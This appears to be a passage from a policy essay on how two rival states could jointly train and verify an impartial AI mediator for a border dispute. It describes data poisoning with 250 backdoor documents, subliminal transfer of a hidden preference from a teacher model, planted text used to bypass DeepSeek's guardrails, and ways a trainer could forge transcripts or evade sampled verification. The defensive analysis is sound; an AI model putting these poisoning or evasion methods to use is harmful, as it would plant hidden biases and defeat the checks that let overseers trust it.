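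Mediation also differs from an arms inspection in its roles. In an arms inspection, one state has the secret and the other inspects. In mediation, A and B both confide in the same machine and depend on its proposals, so each is both host and inspector. With two hosts, the rule that the host supplies the equipment cannot settle who should build the mediator. Reciprocity also offers less protection. A state that cheats as host in an arms inspection has to worry about the next visit, but a rigged mediator might settle the dispute in its owner's favour the first time it is used. Either state can still exercise its veto by refusing to begin.

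MacArthur and colleagues assumed that both sides wanted their agreement to succeed, and left other cases out of their paper. A and B may not be able to assume this about each other. If A is content with the present ceasefire line, it may join the mediation only to find out how little water B would accept. A would then gain from a leak even if the talks failed, so protecting confidences is at least as important as making impartial proposals.

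The two states therefore need separate arrangements for the model's weights and for the computer that runs them. Each state can hold a complete copy of the weights, so neither has to be the sole custodian. The arms-control procedures still apply to the computer because it is a physical object. The states could buy ten identical servers from one batch through a buyer who does not say what they are for. State A would pick two at random to dismantle, State B would pick another two, and a draw that neither controls would choose the working machine from the remaining six. Both states would seal the other five as spares. They would keep the working machine in a third country, behind both states' seals and cameras, because either state would have too many opportunities to tamper with it on its own soil.

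This arrangement would give less assurance for the mediator than for a radiation detector. Kouzes and Fuller wanted the simplest processor that could do the job. But running a 32-billion-parameter model at a useful speed takes chips with tens of billions of transistors, designed by companies that keep many of the details secret. Under the Los Alamos rules, every such chip is a black box. A and B would have to accept that, or settle for a less capable mediator on hardware they could inspect more thoroughly.

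## Writing the training specification together

Before anyone trains the mediator, States A and B have to agree on the training specification and decide who will carry it out. *Brokered Agreements in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Fung and Beschastnikh, 2019) proposes separating two jobs that one organisation usually does. A curator sets the rules for training, and a neutral broker runs it until it meets the curator's conditions. The data suppliers, who need not trust each other, keep their data and send the broker only the model updates they compute from it. A and B would be joint curators, with an outside laboratory as broker, but they would hand over the data itself so that each could read what the other had supplied. Fung and Beschastnikh assume that the broker follows instructions because cheating would ruin its reputation. Two hostile states would want to check that the broker had followed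 instructions by replaying parts of the run, so the specification has to be precise enough for a stranger to repeat the training from it.

### The base model

A's own industry might offer the most capable base model, and it would certainly write A's language well. B would object that A's engineers could have planted something during pretraining. If they hadn't, it is less clear that the model would lean towards A. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) gave four models, including the Chinese Qwen and the Russian GigaChat, a neutral description of a historical event and two countries' accounts of it, then asked which account was right. The models could also answer "both" or "neither", but still showed clear preferences between countries. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power from one actor to another. The researchers expected each model's bias to follow its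 developer's country, but American and Chinese models leaned the same way on every kind of request.

A base model from a third country gives some protection against deliberately planted partiality, because neither party ran the pretraining. It gives much less protection against partiality inherited from the training data, because developers everywhere train on much the same web data.

The states could also choose a base model whose training data is public. B could then search the data for the villages along the ceasefire line, count how often A's names for them appear, and look for pages that somebody seems to have planted. Planted text is a realistic worry. *AI Integrity* reports that in 2025 a lone security researcher, "Pliny the Liberator", placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, which let users bypass the safety guardrails of its R1 model.

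One candidate is Apertus, from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. They released version 1.5 on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* explains that the team continued pretraining the first version, using another 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion for the 70-billion-parameter model. The Swiss AI Initiative publishes the data, code, weights and alignment principles. It counts more than 1,000 languages in the training data, which could help B. The drawback is Apertus's limited capability. One of the project's leaders says that it is not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models, and Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that weaknesses on key tasks still hold it back.

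The other main candidate is Olmo, from the American non-profit Ai2. Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, released in November 2025 with their data, code and saved checkpoints. The larger model is the size that A and B have in mind. In December, Ai2 released Olmo 3.1, which improved the chat and reasoning versions but kept the same 32-billion-parameter base. The European Open Source AI Index also lists the base model's training data as released. Olmo would count as a third-country model too, unless one of the two states is a close American ally.

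Ai2's newest models are much smaller. *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) presents five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Pretraining the largest takes about a week on 16 machines with eight processors each. Each state could afford to repeat that and confirm for itself that the published data produces a model like the published one. But a model this small would probably miss too much in a long border dispute for the extra assurance to be worth it.

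Public training data can also include output from models whose own training data is secret. The essay *Open and Shut* points out that Ai2 used Qwen to generate some of Olmo's mathematical training data and took reasoning examples from GPT-4, and neither model's maker publishes its training data. If B distrusts either maker, part of its worry remains. Even so, a fully open model from a third country looks like the best choice for A and B, and they should accept some loss of capability to get one.

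### The training conversations

The obvious starting point is for each state to contribute the same amount of data. If each supplies 15,000 conversations and a program copies every one with the parties swapped, the total is 2 × 15,000 × 2 = 60,000 conversations. The states should count words as well as conversations, since a long conversation usually influences the weights more than a short one.

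There is good evidence that models need the exchanged copies. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) asked models to evaluate the same policy with different states endorsing it, and the endorser's identity changed the evaluation. If the mediator sees each case both ways round, with the same reply apart from the names, it has a reason to ignore who is who. Write σ(x) for conversation x with the parties exchanged. The pair then pulls on the weights with

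∇L(x, θ) + ∇L(σ(x), θ).

If x is one of the doctored conversations in which the farmers who resemble B move first, then in σ(x) the farmers who resemble A move first. Together, the two conversations do little to make the mediator favour either side, so most of the slant cancels out.

The program has to swap more than names. If A lies upstream in every conversation, A's engineers could write examples that always favour the upstream state, and swapping the names would not remove that bias. Some facts are awkward to swap, such as a treaty that only one state signed, so the specification needs to list what the program changes. Swapped copies also do not guarantee an even-handed result, because the base model may already favour one side.

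A cleverer saboteur can get past the exchange. Suppose A's examples teach the mediator to favour whichever party uses a certain old-fashioned courtesy. The exchanged copies teach the same rule, because in them B uses the courtesy and benefits. A can still exploit the rule, since only A knows that it exists.

### Why a veto over the data is not enough

A mutual veto would let either state strike out any conversation without giving a reason. Striking out a conversation should also remove its exchanged copy, so that neither state can remove only the cases in which its own side gives way. The veto takes little effort and protects well against open favouritism. The volume of reading is not the main obstacle, since the 30,000 originals would take 1,500 hours at three minutes each, or about a month's work for ten people.

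Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) show in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* how few documents a saboteur needs to get past those readers. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training data.

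They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. If 250 examples were also enough for the mediator, A could hide them among its 15,000 conversations, one in every 60, and the exchange program would then double their number.

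Poisoning 250 examples may not always be enough. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and to spot, and a subtle preference for one map might take more examples. The pretraining experiments also used models well under 32 billion parameters, and in one of them further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. But this should give B little comfort. A random sample of 1,000 originals would include at least one of 250 poisoned ones more than 99.9 per cent of the time, yet the reader would see only a polite diplomat making a reasonable proposal.

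Subliminal learning leaves even less for a reader to find. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises it. The experimenters give one model, the teacher, a preference for some animal and have it write text on another subject, such as number sequences. They then filter out any reference to the animal and train a second model, the student, on the remaining text, and the student comes to prefer the same animal.

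Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the two models having the same starting weights. Suppose both start from θ₀, and training the teacher shifts its weights by a small amount δ. For a given text, let J describe how the model's output changes as its weights change. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its own weights move by

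Δθ = η · Jᵀ · J · δ, so δ · Δθ = η · ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction, or at worst sideways, whatever the text is about. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and this is no longer guaranteed.

Most of the experiments support this condition, though it is weaker than it first seemed. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none in either direction between an Olmo model and a Qwen model. Tang and colleagues did find some in much smaller models, mostly with 160 million parameters. Among students whose preference exceeded that of every untreated control, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, 0.8 when both the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data differed,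 and 2.5 when the architectures differed. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes transfer as most consistent between models with a common origin. Later studies have found that ordinary text can pass screening and still carry a preference into a model trained on it.

Because the base model is open, A can download it, train a private copy to favour A, and have the copy write A's 15,000 conversations. B's readers may find nothing wrong with any of them, even though training on them could make the mediator favour A. A might also be able to plant a backdoor this way, since *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that backdoors can pass between models by the same route.

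The two states could make the attack harder by drawing the base model at random from a shortlist after each has published a hash of its conversations. A would then have to write its conversations without knowing which model they would train. This would be a better precaution than banning text from any relative of the base model, because B would have no good way to enforce a ban. The draw would not rule out the attack, since A could prepare some conversations for each candidate, and there are few capable, fully open models to choose from.

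Training data from neutral suppliers would also help. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that compares several datasets for the same task and suppresses traits that only a minority of them carry. One dataset from A and one from B can't form a majority when they differ, so three or four groups of professional mediators would each need to supply a few thousand conversations.

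### Written principles

Sample conversations cannot cover everything, so the states will probably also want written principles. Constitutional AI, a method from the developer Anthropic, trains a model using a list of principles called a constitution. The model first learns from answers revised to fit the principles. Then an AI grader compares answers and rewards the ones that fit the principles better.

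Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had members of the public write the list. They recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company and used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant proposals, which left 275 statements. Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, and the researchers ranked each statement *s* by its group-aware consensus,

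GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s).

This scoring differs from an ordinary majority vote. Suppose 70 per cent of participants are in group 1, and 95 per cent of them like a statement, but only 20 per cent of group 2 do. The statement wins 72.5 per cent of the total vote, yet its score is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. Huang and colleagues took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's existing constitution, and the lowest score they accepted was 0.723. Since neither factor can exceed 1, every selected statement had the estimated support of at least 72.3 per cent of each group. The scoring therefore gives a united minority something close to a veto, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. It would suit A and B, because the larger state's population would not count for more.

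Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, with the same data, settings, random seeds and number of steps. The public's version showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well in language and mathematics. It also refused political questions more often, which the researchers attribute to the public's emphasis on impartiality. This matters to A and B because a mediator that avoids political questions would be useless to them.

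The experiment leaves two larger gaps. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) confirms that nobody had yet studied how closely a model follows any particular principle. The experiment also let the model decide what to do when principles conflict. Between A and B, most of the difficult decisions would involve such conflicts.

Later projects have involved more people in the drafting, but not real adversaries. *Apertus* (2025) describes a charter of eleven principles and a survey of Swiss residents about it, in which 0.3 per cent of responses expressed strong disagreement. That is reassuring for Switzerland, but it may also mean that the principles were too general to provoke disagreement. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes between AI that finds statements that opposed groups already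 agree on and AI that writes a consensus for them. A and B should use only the first kind, because a model that wrote their principles would itself need vetting, which is the problem they started with.

The parties could easily agree on a principle's wording but interpret it differently. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) judges constitutions partly by whether a divided community could reasonably accept them and whether the principles apply broadly. "Treat both parties fairly" easily meets both criteria, but one party may take it to mean equal concessions from today's ceasefire line, and the other may take it to mean equal distance from the line before the war. Research reviewed in C3AI found that a few general principles can make a model relatively harmless, while specific ones are better at steering finer behaviour. The two delegations could therefore attach, say, 40 invented disputes to the principles,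 each with the range of proposals that both consider fair. If they can't agree on a range, they will at least learn that they interpret the principle differently.

### The grader and the teacher

Whoever scores the mediator's practice answers can undo all this care. The simplest protection is to have the grader score every proposal *p* twice, once as written and once with the parties exchanged, and to train on the average:

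s̄(p) = ½ · [s(p) + s(σ(p))].

If a grader adds half a point for anything that helps A, the average score across a proposal's two versions rises by a quarter of a point, whichever state the proposal favours, so the bias no longer affects the ranking. The gap between the two scores is also worth recording, because a grader whose scores change with the names should be replaced. The method works equally well for human and model graders, although humans may remember the first version.

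A teacher model needs stricter rules. Because of subliminal learning, it should not share a base model with the mediator, and the specification should identify the teacher's exact file by its hash. The states also have to decide what the teacher may pass on. In on-policy distillation, a common training method, the mediator writes the practice texts and the teacher supplies a probability for each possible next word. Tang and colleagues transferred animal preferences in this way. A few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, achieved about 90 per cent of the effect of 20,000. B could read every word of such texts without detecting the teacher's influence, because the mediator wrote them and the influence is entirely in the probabilities. A and B would do better to let the teacher return only a written grade with reasons.

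### Drawing the random seeds

A training program uses random numbers to shuffle the conversations, among other things. It generates them from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A state that could choose the seed would have an advantage. Suppose the water share that the finished mediator proposes for A varies with the seed along a bell curve, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. A could train 1,000 private copies and pick the seed that gave it the largest share. That share would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, which is an extra 1.6 per cent of the river. A would not have doctored any data, and a replay of the run would match perfectly.

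The states can avoid this by drawing the seed together, using the hash function H from earlier:

1. A secretly picks a random 256-bit number r_A and publishes the commitment c_A = H("A" ‖ r_A). B does the same with r_B and publishes c_B = H("B" ‖ r_B).
2. When both commitments are public, each state reveals its number, and the other hashes it to check that it matches.
3. They combine the numbers into the seed s = r_A ⊕ r_B. The symbol ⊕ means comparing the two numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ.

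With four-bit numbers, 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. Unlike the commitment to a water share, these commitments don't need an extra random string, because nobody can guess a random 256-bit number.

One honest state is enough to make the draw fair. Suppose B picks its number at random and A cheats. A has to fix r_A when it has seen only c_B, which tells it nothing useful about r_B. For any seed *s* that A would like, exactly one value of r_B produces it, namely r_A ⊕ s. B has picked that value with probability

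P(seed = s) = P(r_B = r_A ⊕ s) = 1/2²⁵⁶.

Every seed is therefore equally likely, whatever A does. The same argument protects A if B is the cheat.

The letters "A" and "B" inside the hashes stop one party from copying the other's commitment. Without them, A could publish B's commitment as its own, wait for B to reveal its number, and then reveal the same number. Any number combined with itself gives 0, so A would know the seed in advance and could have chosen its data to suit that seed.

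The second step still has a weakness. If A reveals first, B knows both numbers and can work out the seed before deciding whether to reveal its own. Suppose half of all seeds suit B. If a refusal leads to a new draw, and B can refuse once, its chance of getting a seed that suits it rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If the parties instead use A's number alone after a refusal, the chance is still 75 per cent, because B can choose between two seeds.

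A short deadline removes much of this advantage. B can't be sure how a seed will turn out without running the 7,500 steps, and ten minutes is not enough for that. But B could quickly check the order in which a seed puts the conversations. Souly and colleagues found that training on clean data after the poisoned data can weaken a backdoor, so a saboteur would prefer a seed that puts its poisoned examples near the end.

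A stronger remedy is for each state to give a copy of its number to the third country that will host the server, once both commitments are public. The host checks each copy against its commitment and publishes the number if the state refuses to reveal it. Even if the host leaks a number early, neither state can change its own, because both are already committed. The states must also freeze the data, code and base model before the draw, so that neither can adjust the data to fit the seed.

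### When to stop, and who may change the text

The safest stopping rule is a fixed number of steps, here 7,500. Developers often prefer to watch the results and decide as they go. For Olmo 3.1, Ai2 continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days. This is sensible for a developer, but it would let one state choose the run, or the moment, that happened to favour it. If A and B want to stop according to a test score, they should fix in advance which test to use and when to run it.

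The states also need a rule for when training fails. After a power cut, the broker can resume from the last checkpoint with the same seed. If the mediator turns out to be poor, the states may have to draw a new seed and start again, but they must decide this jointly and publish the number of discarded runs. Each new seed produces a different mediator, so a state that could reject results freely would soon get one it liked.

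*Living constitutions* (2026) discusses which changes to an AI constitution are routine and which are revisions that should need a higher threshold. A and B could let their technical delegates correct a misprint together and require both governments to approve anything that affects the weights, the prompt or the principles. The document should identify the base model by its hash rather than as "Apertus", since the Swiss team plans regular updates. If changes need both signatures, however, a state can refuse to correct a fault that favours it. Either state should therefore be able to suspend the mediator without the other's consent.

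### Whether the dispute only moves into the drafting

In negotiating the wording of the specification's principles, the two states would largely be fighting their old dispute again. Whether proposals should start from the ceasefire line or the pre-war border is the dispute itself, and no drafting committee can make it a technical question. The specification can at most leave it open by requiring the mediator to treat both maps as claims and to give reasons for any starting point it proposes.

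The objection is much weaker for the other clauses. Neither state knows which seed would help it, so neither has a reason to haggle over a fair draw. Exchanged copies and double grading treat both sides alike. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people who disagree about principles may still accept the result of a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. This is plausible for Americans voting on how a chatbot should behave, but less so for governments with territory at stake, although governments also sign treaties whose later effects they cannot foresee.

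Moving part of the dispute into the drafting also helps because B's lawyers can spot a slanted clause and refuse it, whereas nobody can find a slant by reading 32 billion weights. The main drawback is delay. The American and Russian experts on the AVNG spent years on a machine with only three indicator lights, and a state that already holds the disputed riverbank loses nothing by waiting. B would be wise to insist on a date after which either side may publish the draft and a list of the clauses each has refused.

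## Checking that the training run followed the specification

Once States A and B have frozen the specification and drawn the seed, the outside laboratory acting as broker runs the 7,500 steps and delivers 64 gigabytes of weights. The states can't tell from the file how the weights were produced. The laboratory could have added a few hundred conversations to the training data, or edited the weights after the last step, perhaps as a favour to one of the states. The surest check is to repeat the entire run. Cheaper methods repeat a sample of it, or rely on a mathematical proof or a chip's signature.

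### Repeating the whole run

Each state can train the mediator on its own machines from the frozen specification and hash the resulting weights. State A knows that its own run was honest, so if its hash matches the laboratory's, A knows that the laboratory delivered the right weights. State B can do the same, so neither has to trust the laboratory or the other state.

For fine-tuning, this is surprisingly cheap. Suppose the 60,000 conversations average 2,000 tokens each, or 120 million tokens in all. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the run needs about

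6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (1.2 × 10⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A machine with eight H100s, a type of Nvidia processor widely used for AI, could sustain about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and finish the run in two hours. Even if this estimate is ten times too low, the run would take less than a day. Pretraining a model of the same size on 6 trillion tokens would require 50,000 times as much computation, which would take the same machine more than 11 years.

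Checking is difficult because two honest runs can end with different weights. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding 0.004 again still gives 1.00. But 0.004 + 0.004 is 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain that a graphics processor splits each large calculation among thousands of threads, and that the split varies between types of processor because they differ in memory and number of computing units. Training on three types of Nvidia processor gave three different results, whose hashes would not match, even with the same software and random seed and with the software's deterministic settings switched on.

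The states should require the weights to match exactly. If they accepted weights that were merely close, a saboteur could hide small changes within the tolerance. To make an exact match possible, the specification should name the processor, the driver and the software libraries, and fix the order of every addition. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reported that these measures slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. At that rate, the mediator's two-hour run would take at most ten minutes longer. Training slows much more when developers split individual layers across processors, because the deterministic settings then waste 64 to 89 per cent of the bandwidth between them. The mediator should therefore be small enough to train without splitting its layers.

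Export controls might prevent B from buying the processor that A uses, or B might distrust it. In Srivastava and colleagues' method for this case, both sides calculate with 64-bit numbers and round each intermediate result to 32 bits. Discrepancies between processors start in the last digits, so the rounding usually removes them. The rounding fails to do so when a result lies almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, since one processor may round up and the other down. The first trainer therefore logs which way it rounds these results, and the second rounds them the same way. This gave exactly the same weights on all three types of processor, but the largest model they tried was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, about 270 times smaller than the mediator. Calculating with 64-bit numbers is also slow.

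A newer tool, *Hawkeye* (2026), requires no changes to the original training. It reproduces an Nvidia GPU's matrix multiplications bit for bit on a CPU, provided the user knows which GPU model was used. It succeeded in every test on 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. A CPU is far too slow to repeat the whole run, but B could use one to check a few steps on hardware that Nvidia did not make.

If the final hashes differ, the two sides can quickly find the first step they dispute. In Srivastava and colleagues' method, each side arranges the hashes of its saved states in a Merkle tree, in which every hash above the bottom row is a hash of the ones beneath it. The top hash therefore commits a side to its whole record. The two sides compare their top hashes, then repeatedly compare the two halves below and move into the first half that differs. Each round halves the number of steps left to search, so 7,500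 steps take 13 rounds (2¹³ = 8,192). The search ends at a single step that both sides began with the same weights and ended with different ones, which a neutral party can rerun in seconds.

A mismatch can have an innocent cause. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that a hash can fail because a cosmic ray flipped one bit. The check deters nobody if cheats can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement soon collapses if the other side treats every fault as cheating. Cankaya wants rivals to settle in advance how they will investigate. A and B could agree that each reruns the disputed step on three of its own machines, since a chance fault almost certainly won't recur.

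### Replaying chosen steps

When a full replay costs too much, one side can train the mediator and keep a transcript of the training, and the other side can replay parts of it. The trainer has to commit to the transcript before learning which parts the other side will pick.

In the first schemes of this kind, known as proof of learning, the trainer handed over weights saved during the run, and a verifier repeated the training between some of them to check that the results matched, within a margin for rounding. Researchers soon showed that a trainer could forge a transcript that passed. The forgeries worked because the trainer could choose the starting weights, tailor the data to weights it already had, and keep discrepancies within the rounding margin. Later schemes fix the starting weights and the data order beforehand, and some also eliminate the rounding margin.

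Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter goal, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data. Let D* be the data that really produced the weights and D the data that the trainer declares. A valid protocol must

- accept an honest trainer's transcript with probability at least 1 − δ₁, and
- reject, with probability at least 1 − δ₂, any transcript with D ≠ D* that an adversary could feasibly compute,

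where δ₁ and δ₂ are both much smaller than 1/2. The second condition has to hold even against a cheat who spends more on the forgery than the training cost, which proof of learning did not require. Choi and colleagues do not claim to have met the definition. They offer a set of tests that make forgery harder.

One of these ties the random seed to the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(d_a) ‖ r),

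where d₁ to d_a are the training items and r is a short random number. Changing one letter in one conversation gives a different seed and so reshuffles the entire run, which stops a trainer from designing data around known weights. In the original scheme the trainer picks r and can therefore try several seeds. A and B could use their jointly drawn number for r instead, which would combine the two protections.

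The most reliable test is to retrain a segment. The verifier starts from saved weights Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the declared data and gets Ŵᵢ, then compares this with the trainer's Wᵢ. The error, as a share of the distance that the weights moved, is

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖).

It should be close to zero if the transcript is true. Retraining is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for something cheaper to run on every segment. They found that a language model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and that the effect then slowly fades. They measure it for a text d and weights W as

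M(d, W) = (average error on texts kept out of training) − (error on d).

If the trainer used the declared data in the declared order, M should jump at the expected checkpoint. Testing 1 per cent of the data this way takes about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training.

The researchers tried the tests mainly on a GPT-2 model trained for 18,000 steps, with weights saved every 1,000. The memorisation test exposed a transcript that joined two different runs together, and another with invented checkpoints between real ones. It was also good at detecting when a trainer had left out declared data. It could not reveal added data, because the verifier cannot test texts it has never seen. When the researchers secretly added 5 per cent more data, all of it computer code, to one segment, the weights moved suspiciously far, and retraining that segment confirmed the fraud. A trainer can hide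 the extra movement by also leaving out some declared data, though the memorisation test may then detect the omission.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments and cannot yet detect a backdoor. These gaps may not matter much to a regulator checking whether a company trained on a forbidden library, but they are the main worry for A and B, because 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the models that Souly and colleagues trained.

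The verifier in this protocol sees all the data and weights. If the trainer wants to keep them secret, Choi and colleagues suggest replaying the steps on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, an idea they credit to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The cluster would be air-gapped (not connected to any outside network). The trainer would give the verifier only hashes, and load the matching data and weights onto the cluster. The cluster would report whether the steps matched.

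A and B have already agreed to show each other their conversations, so they can fine-tune without such a cluster. They would need one if, for instance, A wanted to contribute records of past secret negotiations. They could host it in the third country that will keep the working server, with the same random selection and seals. But B would then have to accept conversations that its own readers had never seen, which is a large concession in exchange for better data.

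### How many steps to replay

Suppose a trainer altered k of the N steps and the verifier replays n of them, chosen at random. Each altered step escapes with probability 1 − n/N, so the chance of missing all of them is about

(1 − n/N)ᵏ.

A saboteur could pack 250 poisoned conversations into 32 batches of eight, which gives k = 32 and N = 7,500. Someone who edits the weights directly between two steps needs only one false step.

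| Steps replayed | Chance of missing 32 altered steps | Chance of missing one altered step |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 72% | 99% |
| 300 | 27% | 96% |
| 700 | 4% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 87% |
| 7,500 | 0% | 0% |

Sampling therefore works well against tampering spread over many steps and very badly against a single edit. These figures also assume that the verifier can start from any step, which requires saving the state of the training run at all 7,500 steps. The weights alone would fill 480 terabytes, and an exact replay also needs the optimiser state (the running averages that most training programs keep for each weight).

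If the laboratory saves everything only once every 100 steps, the verifier has 75 segments to choose from, and a saboteur can put all 32 altered steps into one of them. Replaying three segments takes as much work as replaying 300 separate steps, but it misses the fraud 96 per cent of the time instead of 27 per cent. Replaying seven segments still misses it 91 per cent of the time.

The laboratory could publish a hash for every step, which takes only 240 kilobytes in all, and recompute the missing states when someone asks for them. But nearly every segment would contain at least one of 700 randomly chosen steps, so the laboratory would have to repeat most of the run. A and B should simply replay all of a two-hour job.

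For longer runs, if n random checks find no failures, the verifier can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If a fraction p of all steps were false, n random checks would find none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 300 checks the limit is 1 per cent, which would still allow 75 false steps and 600 doctored conversations. For 700 checks it is 0.43 per cent, or 32 steps.

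How the steps are chosen matters as much as how many are checked. Each state should randomly select its own steps after the laboratory has published its hashes, without telling the laboratory beforehand which steps it will check. If A were colluding with the laboratory, A's sample would be worthless, but B's would remain fully valid.

### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) shift most of the work of checking to the trainer. Their program runs during training and records every step in what they call a tape, which an outsider can later check without any retraining.

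For each step, the program records a hash of the data and a short summary, or sketch, of the weights before and after. To make the sketch, it multiplies each matrix of weights θ by a fixed, narrow matrix Q with perpendicular columns of length 1, and hashes the product θQ. An edit Δ leaves the sketch unchanged only if ΔQ = 0. Liu and Sharma prove that such an edit must alter a great many weights, so a spot check of individual weights is likely to find a changed one. They also tried to train a 100-million-parameter model to behave differently while keeping its sketch, but every attempt changed the sketch.

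The records form a hash chain. Each contains a hash of the previous record and a signature made with a key that the program uses only once, so changing an early record would invalidate all the later ones. After recording the outcome of a step, the program uses a number computed from the record to decide whether to replay that step. The trainer cannot predict this number, so it cannot cheat only on steps that won't be replayed. In a replay, the program repeats the calculation and compares the sketch, the whole optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight.

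Training a model of 2.02 billion parameters on two processors took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory when 1 per cent of steps were replayed. Liu and Sharma describe the system as the first of its kind to work at this scale with practical overheads. The mediator is 16 times larger, so its overhead could differ.

The system almost always detected data tampering at the levels that earlier research had found harmful. But Liu and Sharma spread the tampering evenly over the run, which makes it easier for random checks to catch. Replaying 1 per cent of the mediator's run would check only 75 steps, and the table shows that 32 altered steps would go undetected 72 per cent of the time. Raising the replay rate to 10 per cent would cut this to about 3 per cent but take longer.

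A trainer might also repeat the training run until the random checks happened to miss the fraud. Liu and Sharma forbid this by giving each run a number that is valid for one attempt and counting an abandoned run as a failure. They add that a cheat would need about 100 full attempts anyway. That cannot be right for a small fraud, which would usually escape the checks the first time, so A and B would have to enforce the one-attempt rule strictly.

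The system also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the verifier has a trustworthy copy of the starting weights and optimiser state. A and B have one, because the specification identifies the base model by its hash. The second, which should worry them more, is that the attestor, the part of the program that holds the keys and signs the tape, is secure. In the fast version, the attestor is a deliberately scrambled program running on the trainer's machine, and the scheme fails if the trainer can copy, alter or imitate it. Liu and Sharma call its security an engineering assumption. That assumption may be reasonable for academics competing on a leaderboard, the use they have in mind, but a state with a professional intelligence service has the time and staff to reverse-engineer such a program. A slower version replaces the scrambled program with cryptographic proofs. The states could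 also keep the sketches and hash chain and do the replays on their own machines.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a run followed the specification without exposing the data or the weights, much as the cups of marbles showed that two numbers matched. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) worked out what such a proof should guarantee. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to language models. Its proof fails, except with negligible probability, if the trainer swaps in a forbidden example, skips or reorders an update, or changes a setting. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs do not hide the training procedure, but A and B have no reason to hide it from each other because they wrote it together.

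To make a proof, the trainer rewrites a training step as a long list of equations in whole numbers. It commits to the weights and every intermediate value, then answers random challenges that it could not pass if any equation were false. Most of the equations concern matrix multiplications, where each entry in the result is a long sum. A technique called sumcheck lets a verifier confirm a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so 30 rounds are enough for a billion terms. The finished proof takes seconds at most to check, but making it is slow because the trainer has to process all the intermediate values in a form of arithmetic that AI chips handle badly.

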